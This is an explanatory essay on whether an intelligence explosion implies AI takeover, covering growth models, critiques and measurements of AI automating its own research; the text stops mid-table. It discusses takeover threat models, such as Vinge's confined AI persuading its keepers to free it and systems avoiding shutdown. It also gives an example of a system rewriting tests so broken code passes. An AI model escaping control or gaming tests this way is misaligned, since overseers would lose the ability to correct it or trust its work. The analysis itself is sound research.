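# Does an intelligence explosion imply that AI would take over?

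## What is an intelligence explosion, and why is it linked to AI takeover?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress happen in months or less. It happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does some or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. On a small scale, a model might find a more efficient training method for its successor, which then finds an even more efficient one. If such rounds followed each other so quickly that a company made five ordinary years of progress in six months, that would be an intelligence explosion.

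In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future that people did not freely give and cannot take back, for example by running a country's army, power grid and banks and ignoring every order to return them. This differs from an intelligence explosion, which concerns how fast a technology improves. Many writers expect a takeover to follow naturally from an explosion, and some define the explosion so broadly that it includes a takeover, but the statistician who coined the term "intelligence explosion" did neither.

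### Good's argument and its proviso

The worry about controlling AI is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Turing said that a thinking machine might outthink people, and that even if they could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they ought to feel greatly humbled.

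I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, added the idea of machines that build better machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the name "ultraintelligent" to a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then goes as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
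2. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better at designing machines than any person.
3. People designed the first such machine, so it can design one better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same in its turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is then the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

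Good passed quickly over the third line, which the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out in *The Singularity* (2010). Good spent more effort explaining why anyone would build such a machine. The British computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with only human intelligence, since having children was an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed, but thought that for twice the money the machine could probably be made ultraintelligent.

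The proviso about docility applies only to the fifth line. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed, whether or not it was docile, but people could then stop inventing and live off the results only if it was. He also left the outcome open elsewhere in the paper. Another author had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds. Good put the machine's value at a million times that, but added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make humanity redundant. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that an explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that what mattered was giving the machines the aim of serving human beings.

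Later writers often leave out the proviso. James Barrat complains about this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and Chalmers ends his quotation of Good just before the proviso. Barrat also found that Good changed his mind. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In a 1998 biographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. His later view relies on a premise about rivalry between nations that is not part of the 1965 argument.

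### How "singularity" joined the claims

The word "singularity", which Good never used, came from the mathematician John von Neumann. A colleague recalled in 1958 that von Neumann had talked of accelerating technology approaching some "essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential element. He expected people to have the means of creating it within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. AI was only one of the routes he listed, along with computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

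Vinge quoted Good's passage, including the proviso, but objected that Good had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences". He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge's "singularity" thus covered both runaway machine improvement and the loss of human control. Besides the rabbit analogy, he gave two arguments that control would fail. The first was that a confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that also set it free. The second was that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Both arguments could fail even if Good was right about machine design, because they concern confinement and competition. Vinge did not think the outcome was settled. He could also imagine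 a universe of "benevolent gods", and he thought people might still influence how the change began.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word "singularity" with a 2005 book and gave it a different meaning. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he uses it for the moment when people merge with AI by adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to their own brains, which he expects around 2045. He calls the term a metaphor, denies that the rate of change will become infinite, and thinks people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. In this forecast, there is hardly a separate group of machines that could take over from humanity.

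By 2007 the meanings had multiplied so far that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools:

| School | Main claim | Strong version | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up | The curves are smooth enough to date future inventions | Kurzweil, among others |
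| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future far stranger than gadgets could | Nobody can predict that future at all | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The feedback surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' main claims support one another, but that the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 is predicting what the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable, and is also ignoring the speed-up that the Intelligence Explosion school expects. His list does not include the claim that machines will dominate people. The strong Event Horizon thesis even counts against a confident forecast of takeover, because if people cannot foresee anything a superhuman mind will do, they cannot foresee that it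 will seize control.

### The terms in use

Current debates rely on a more exact vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software intelligence explosion | An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms and training on roughly fixed hardware | A company's AI makes training a thousand times more efficient in a year in which the company buys almost no new chips |
| Superintelligence | An AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work | One system does better physics than any physicist and better legal work than any lawyer, and so on through nearly every field |
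| Takeoff | The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence | A takeoff of three days would be fast, and one of thirty years slow |
| Generation time | The time one round of improvement takes, from one AI system to the better system it helped to build | A model finished in March helps to produce a better one by June, so the generation time is three months |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world | One state can disable every other state's weapons without fear of retaliation |
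| Misalignment | A difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend | Developers want working code, and the system rewrites the tests so that broken code passes |
| Instrumental convergence | The thesis that very different goals give reasons for the same means, such as survival and resources | A system that seeks a cure for cancer and one that seeks to win at chess can both use more computers, and both fail if someone switches them off |
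| Whole-brain emulation | Software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does | A program made from a scan of a pianist's brain plays and reminisces as the pianist did |
| Mind uploading | The transfer or copying of a person's mind to a computer, usually by whole-brain emulation | A dying woman pays a company to scan her brain, in the hope of waking up as the program |

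The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most of the writers he discusses have a faster intelligence explosion in mind. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work shaped the debate, calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

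Explosions also differ in what drives them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes the software kind from an "AI-technology" explosion, in which AI also improves chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion, in which AI improves chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays because each round requires only training a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building factories.

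### Takeover, extinction and rule by a few

People use "AI takeover" loosely for several bad outcomes. A takeover could cause human extinction, but it could also leave everyone alive and comfortable, without any say in what happens next. Vinge thought physical extinction may not be the scariest possibility. Humanity could also die out without any AI taking control, for instance if a terrorist group used an obedient AI to design a virus.

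Rule by a few people is different from AI takeover. Suppose a general commands an army of AI systems that do exactly as they are told, and uses them to abolish elections. Most citizens have lost control of their future to the general. Better alignment would not have helped these citizens, because the AI systems were already perfectly aligned with their user.

An AI that takes control nobody gave it has taken over, even if it means well and governs better than people did. An example would be a superintelligence that pushed governments aside because it could run hospitals and courts better. If people instead gave it those tasks by a free vote and could reverse the decision at the next election, it would not have taken over.

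Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for people if AI far surpasses human intelligence: extinction, isolation from the AI systems, life alongside them as inferiors, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. At least the last of these need not involve a takeover.

### Implication, likelihood and the four steps

In the strict sense, an explosion *implies* a takeover only if an explosion without a takeover is impossible. The probability of takeover given an explosion, written P(takeover | explosion), would then be 1, and one coherent counterexample would refute the claim. A weaker claim is that an explosion makes takeover *more likely*, meaning that P(takeover | explosion) is greater than P(takeover | no explosion). Droughts make forest fires more likely in this sense, although many droughts pass without a fire.

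Some definitions of an intelligence explosion include AI takeover, which makes the strict claim true by definition. Thorstad, who argues against the singularity hypothesis, describes it as growth that continues until artificial agents are firmly in control of human destiny. Anyone who uses that definition must still show that rapid progress in AI would go that far. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, makes the weaker claim that an explosion could raise the risk from AI smarter than humans, because safeguards that suit slow progress may be useless in a sudden jump. She writes that such AI could threaten humanity even without rapid self-improvement.

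The usual route from explosion to takeover has four steps: growth, lead, power, and use against people.

**Growth.** An intelligence explosion requires AI to accelerate its own improvement until years of progress fit into months. This might never happen. Even if AI did nearly all AI research, each new idea could be harder to find than the last, so that ever better AI researchers produced only steady progress. People could also prevent an explosion by law or by force.

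The link to takeover depends on the explosion putting one AI system, or one group of systems acting together, far ahead of the rest. If five companies reached the same stage within weeks, bought similar chips and copied one another's methods, all five could make years of progress in months without any of them getting far ahead.

**Power.** To take over, a system needs a big enough lead to overpower everyone else. It could be unmatched in mathematics and strategy and still depend on power stations that people guard. If it needed years to acquire its own factories and weapons, people would have time to respond, and Turing's power switch would still work. Vinge's fast-thinking captive is a reply to this case, because a clever enough captive might persuade its guards to let it out. But rapid improvement doesn't guarantee that it would succeed.

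**Use against people.** Finally, the system has to use its power to take control. Good's docile machine could dominate the world, but instead it explains to people how to keep it in check and accepts their corrections.

If growth fails, there is no explosion, so that case doesn't refute the strict claim that an explosion implies takeover. The other three cases describe explosions without takeover, and any one of them is enough to refute the claim. How probable they are is a separate question. The steps also affect one another, since faster growth makes a head start of a few weeks a bigger advantage.

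### Two questions about brains

Whole-brain emulation and mind uploading are often discussed alongside the intelligence explosion, partly because Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines and Good's runaway self-improvement are both called "the singularity". The scientific question about uploading is whether a computer can run a particular human brain as software, closely enough that the program behaves as the person did. A separate question is whether the person would survive the move, which Chalmers divides into whether the program would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He notes that a perfect twin would have all his qualities, but killing him and sparing the twin would still kill him. Engineers could therefore succeed completely at emulation even if everyone they uploaded died in the process.

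AI can improve AI before either question is settled, because a program can write better training code without a brain scan.

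## Under what conditions would AI that improves AI become explosive?

AI systems could go on improving one another forever without getting much better. In an example adapted from Chalmers, an AI system designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, that successor designs one that is 5% more intelligent than itself, and the series continues with the gain halving each time. No system in the series is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. If the gain stayed at 10% instead, the forty-ninth successor would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the first system.

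The series that real progress resembles depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder. The speed of progress also depends on how long each round takes.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turned Good's short passage into an explicit argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

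1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a legal ban. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because the conclusion would be nearly empty if defeaters included everything that could prevent superintelligence. He thinks the most likely defeater is that people or AI systems choose not to continue. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that their government would probably not block AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

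For the first premise, he argues that engineers could emulate a brain, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it too. The second premise assumes that AI will come from a method people can extend. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to extend that method to produce geniuses. A learning algorithm can usually be improved.

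The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he cites the fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person, which led one to design a computer and the other to design nothing of importance.

By "soon after" Chalmers means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. His conclusion could be true if AI++ arrived thirty years after AI+, even if years of progress were never compressed into months. Arguing for an intelligence explosion therefore requires a stronger claim about speed than the one in his argument.

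### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that growth would then stay fast for many rounds of improvement. The Turing example dates from the early days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round. It also concerns skill at design, which may differ from intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design a computer.

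Chalmers answers the point about design with a second version of his argument, which leaves out intelligence and relies on any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. But he has no good answer to the point about timing, because one example cannot support a claim about every later generation.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Sustaining Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took roughly eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that using AI researchers would not help, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

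Harder problems slow progress only if research effort grows more slowly than the difficulty, so the objection that problems get harder is weaker than it looks. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled a little over four times, while transistor counts doubled about twenty-one times. If the chips had done the research themselves, research effort could have grown much faster than the difficulty.

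Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this comparison with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress speeds up from there depends on how many papers the later doublings need.

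| Case | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Steady growth | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Explosion | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, stays steady if it needs exactly twice as many, and slows down if it needs more. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases.

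Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leaves the last tenth alone, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He expects bottlenecks in hardware, because mines, power supplies and factories take time to build. He also suspects that computer scientists may already be close to the best possible versions of long-studied algorithms, but recent discoveries by AI count against this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including faster ways to multiply matrices. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But these results do not show how much room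 remains for improving AI training. Even a tenfold limit would allow an intelligence explosion, since ten years of progress would fit into one.

The physical limits Thorstad describes mostly concern chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. A software intelligence explosion would run on chips that already exist, so these limits would not prevent it from starting. It would still have a ceiling, because a fixed amount of hardware limits what any program can do.

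His last objection is that intelligence rises much more slowly than its inputs. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the chess result depends partly on the scale. The usual chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This weakens one piece of Thorstad's evidence, but it doesn't show that research ability keeps pace with computing power.

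Thorstad concludes that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. In reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, separate a strong hypothesis about growth from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

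### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of the feedback loop use some form of this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r sets how much the AI's present ability affects the speed of growth. If r is 0, a more able system improves no faster than a less able one. If r is 1, a system that is twice as able improves twice as fast, and if r is 2, it improves four times as fast.

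It follows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the schedules look like this:

| r | Type of growth | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |

When r is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that their total length is finite. In the last row they add up to 24 months, and A passes every finite level before then, which is called a finite-time singularity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real AI to reach infinity. The model is meant to apply only until some limit takes over.

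The simplest case is r = 1. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) uses it to argue that automated AI research could produce rapid exponential progress, provided that AI overcomes bottlenecks such as slow experiments and limited data. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were already growing exponentially under human researchers, as he also notes, so an exponential curve is not evidence that AI has started to improve itself.

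Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on more than the exponent. Exponential growth can be slow, as in Thorstad's example of a quantity that takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. But a quantity that doubles every month also grows exponentially, and it grows a thousandfold in ten months. Growth with r above 1 could start so slowly that nothing dramatic happens for a century.

In Bostrom's best-known model, intelligence grows hyperbolically. It doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Bostrom gets this result by assuming that improvements become easier as the system becomes more intelligent. He bases the assumption on Moore's law, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort grew eighteenfold, so the same history suggests that improvements become harder. This is a strong objection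 to Bostrom's model, but growth can be hyperbolic even when improvements become harder.

### When AI does the research

A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 shows how. In Ord's notation, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

In this model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases their output by only 62%. β is above 0 and represents ideas becoming harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1−β, which is less than 1, so progress is slower than exponential, as Thorstad would expect.

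The result changes if AI does the research. Let C be the available computing power, and let A now be the efficiency of the AI software, meaning the amount of research work it does with a given amount of computing power. The total research labour L is then C × A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra AI researchers add more than the growing difficulty takes away. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If the values are swapped, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

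The model treats two copies of an AI researcher as two researchers. In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's paper, a reader objected that copies share training and blind spots, whereas science depends on people who disagree. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary researcher, Ava, could retrain and come up with different ideas, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less talented ones. The reader accepted this for a few copies but expected groupthink from a company of Avas. In Jones's terms, they disagree about how high λ is when the researchers are copies, and progress speeds up only if λ stays above β.

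### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought also uses the letter r, but for the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, which Eth and Davidson call the returns to software R&D. The threshold is still 1, but the numbers are otherwise different. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the exponent in the growth equation is 1.5, while Forethought's r is 2.

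Most of the historical estimates that Forethought collected are above 1:

| Field | Software doublings per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4, very roughly |

They consider the image-recognition estimate more relevant to advanced AI than those for chess, linear programming, reinforcement learning or logic solvers. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. They adjust it upwards for improvements that the data leave out, such as better ways of using a model after training and entirely new abilities, which gives a best guess of about 1 to 4.

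That guess comes from years in which researchers had rapidly growing computing power for experiments, and each new scale of hardware offered easy discoveries that nobody had looked for. In a software intelligence explosion, the hardware stays fixed, so Forethought lowers the best guess to about 0.5 to 2. Both adjustments are largely judgement, and the final range includes values at which progress would fizzle out as well as values at which it would explode. Eth and Davidson consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody prevents it, which is about as strong a claim as their evidence supports.

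Suppose that the first doubling of software after full automation takes one month. If Forethought's r is 0.7, which is below the threshold, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing further. If r is 3, which is above the threshold, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole infinite series of doublings would end after about 81 days if nothing interrupted it. Even with r at 0.7, there would be a year of progress roughly as fast as today's, at a time when AI could already do all AI research.

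### Why the length of each round matters

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, because a company has to design, train and deploy a model before the model can help with its successor. Ord shows that this changes the result. Suppose a system of ability A gains A² in each round. In the continuous equation, its ability would become infinite in a finite time. In rounds, a system that starts at 2 reaches 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. If every round takes a year, growth is far faster than exponential, but ability is still finite on every date, because only a limited number of rounds have happened by then and each adds a finite amount.

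Ord proves that growth in rounds reaches infinity in a finite time only if it meets both of these conditions:

- **The generation times shrink fast enough.** Infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite period. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continued in the same way, take two years in total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year take forever, although they also shrink towards zero.
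- **The gains add up without limit.** They don't have to grow. Adding one unit of ability in every round is enough.

Even with enormous gains per round, growth won't reach infinity in a finite time if generation times shrink too slowly. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects that growth could be faster than exponential for a while without heading for infinity in this way.

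A scenario from 1985 by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Computing speed doubles every two years, and at some point AI takes over the work of designing faster computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After four years, infinitely many doublings have occurred. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a faster mind is not necessarily a more intelligent one. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would go to infinity within the four years.

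Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because making and installing new chips takes at least that long. The rounds then take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 years, and so on.

| Years since the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times |
| 3.75 | 16 times | 16 times |
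| 4 | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 | – | 512 times |
| 10 | – | about 537 million times |

With the floor, growth no longer becomes infinite and is eventually exponential. But each year then brings four doublings, which would have taken eight years at the original pace. This is still an intelligence explosion if the extra speed brings better AI at the same rate. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require a mathematical singularity, so Ord's result doesn't refute the argument for one.

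The example is still optimistic about hardware. Each doubling under Moore's law has required more labour and capital than the last, and having faster designers does not double the speed of building a factory.

### Experiments and training runs

In a software intelligence explosion, the lowest possible generation time depends mainly on experiments and training.

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits how many they can run. Forethought answers that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing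 power. AI systems doing the research could also find mistakes before an experiment starts, and stop it as soon as they have the important results. Eth and Davidson concede that such workarounds could themselves slow progress.

Training a leading model can take months. If a run takes two months and new algorithms make training thirty times as efficient, a company could cut the next run to twenty days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

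Ord doubts that the runs can keep getting shorter. An AI agent can already rewrite its own scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) in seconds, but he expects such fast feedback loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. Improving the model through better pretraining, the first phase in which it learns from huge amounts of text, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

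He is probably right that some minimum remains, but it would have to be fairly long to rule out an explosion. A minimum of twenty days would still allow eighteen rounds a year.

### Where growth would level off

Ord describes a plausible explosion in four phases:

1. Human researchers produce exponential progress at today's sort of pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
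3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

An intelligence explosion could stop far below the level of the best possible mind. It might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict every chaotic system.

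We can infer little about the limit of growth from its speed. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which the world's population was growing hyperbolically and would become infinite by 2026. The growth had been real, but it slowed, and the projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion people by 2100. Genewein and colleagues expect AI growth to slow eventually into a similar S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows when.

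The ceiling is probably well above human level. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence, and Forethought adds that humans are just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation for training than a human brain uses before adulthood, so their training could become much more efficient. These arguments do not show that self-improvement would get anywhere near the ceiling.

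Measurements during an explosion would not settle the matter either. Suppose a company's AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard growth equation, this would look like the start of hyperbolic growth. But Ord shows that growth continuing in this pattern would be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, and that growth could also stop in the fourth month. He recommends that leading AI companies report their generation times, because these show how quickly improvements could compound.

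### More efficient AI and more intelligent AI

In the AI version of Jones's model, A stands for efficiency, so the model describes what Ord calls an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". If software became a thousand times as efficient, a company could run a thousand copies of the same AI researcher on the chips that used to run one. Together they would do far more work, but each would be no more intelligent than before. A thousand copies may be no better than one at solving a problem that needs an idea this kind of AI cannot have.

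Efficiency gains can often lead to more intelligent AI, because a company that needs less computing power to train a given model can train a larger one instead, and larger models tend to have new abilities. Since AI could also work directly on making its successors more intelligent, Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

However, he doubts that unlimited computing power would improve every ability. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and AI may improve less in work without clear right answers. Chalmers similarly points out that a self-improving ability such as programming could improve explosively while the ability to solve social problems or wage war hardly changed.

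Some popular measures of AI capability could go to infinity without AI becoming superintelligent. For example, an AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would reach that success rate on the kind of task in the test, however long the task is. It might still be bad at learning new things or having original ideas.

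An AI system can also get better at a task without getting better at improving AI. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can produce better and better agents while using a fixed method to update them. For example, an agent may learn to repair more software faults each month while the procedure that trains it stays the same. Improvement is recursive in their sense only if that procedure also gets better. They add that gains in one round do not guarantee gains in the next.

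## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the pace of progress has roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. Nobody has yet shown that such a speed-up would compound enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

Suppose an AI company's researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI takes over all the coding. If the researchers then spend the freed hours waiting for experiments to finish, the company's models may improve no faster than before, even though much of its work is automated. Even if the models improve twice as fast, the pace could stay at that level for years. An intelligence explosion would require each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

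According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the use of AI in AI development as the start of the feedback loop that Good described, while others see the AI systems as ordinary tools, much like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The model may finish much sooner than a person would. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and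 public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The analyst could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

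The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes therefore added much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

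For self-improvement, it matters more that a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, because reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check, works best there. A computer can't readily check whether a line of research is promising, because the answer may take months to arrive. METR has started to test models on such work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

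*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on another benchmark, where models work without external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

### What AI does inside the companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own research. According to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), its coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, up from less than one before June. This measure counts all running time, including time spent on work that fails. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown as well.

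Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November with estimates of how often agents complete a task without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

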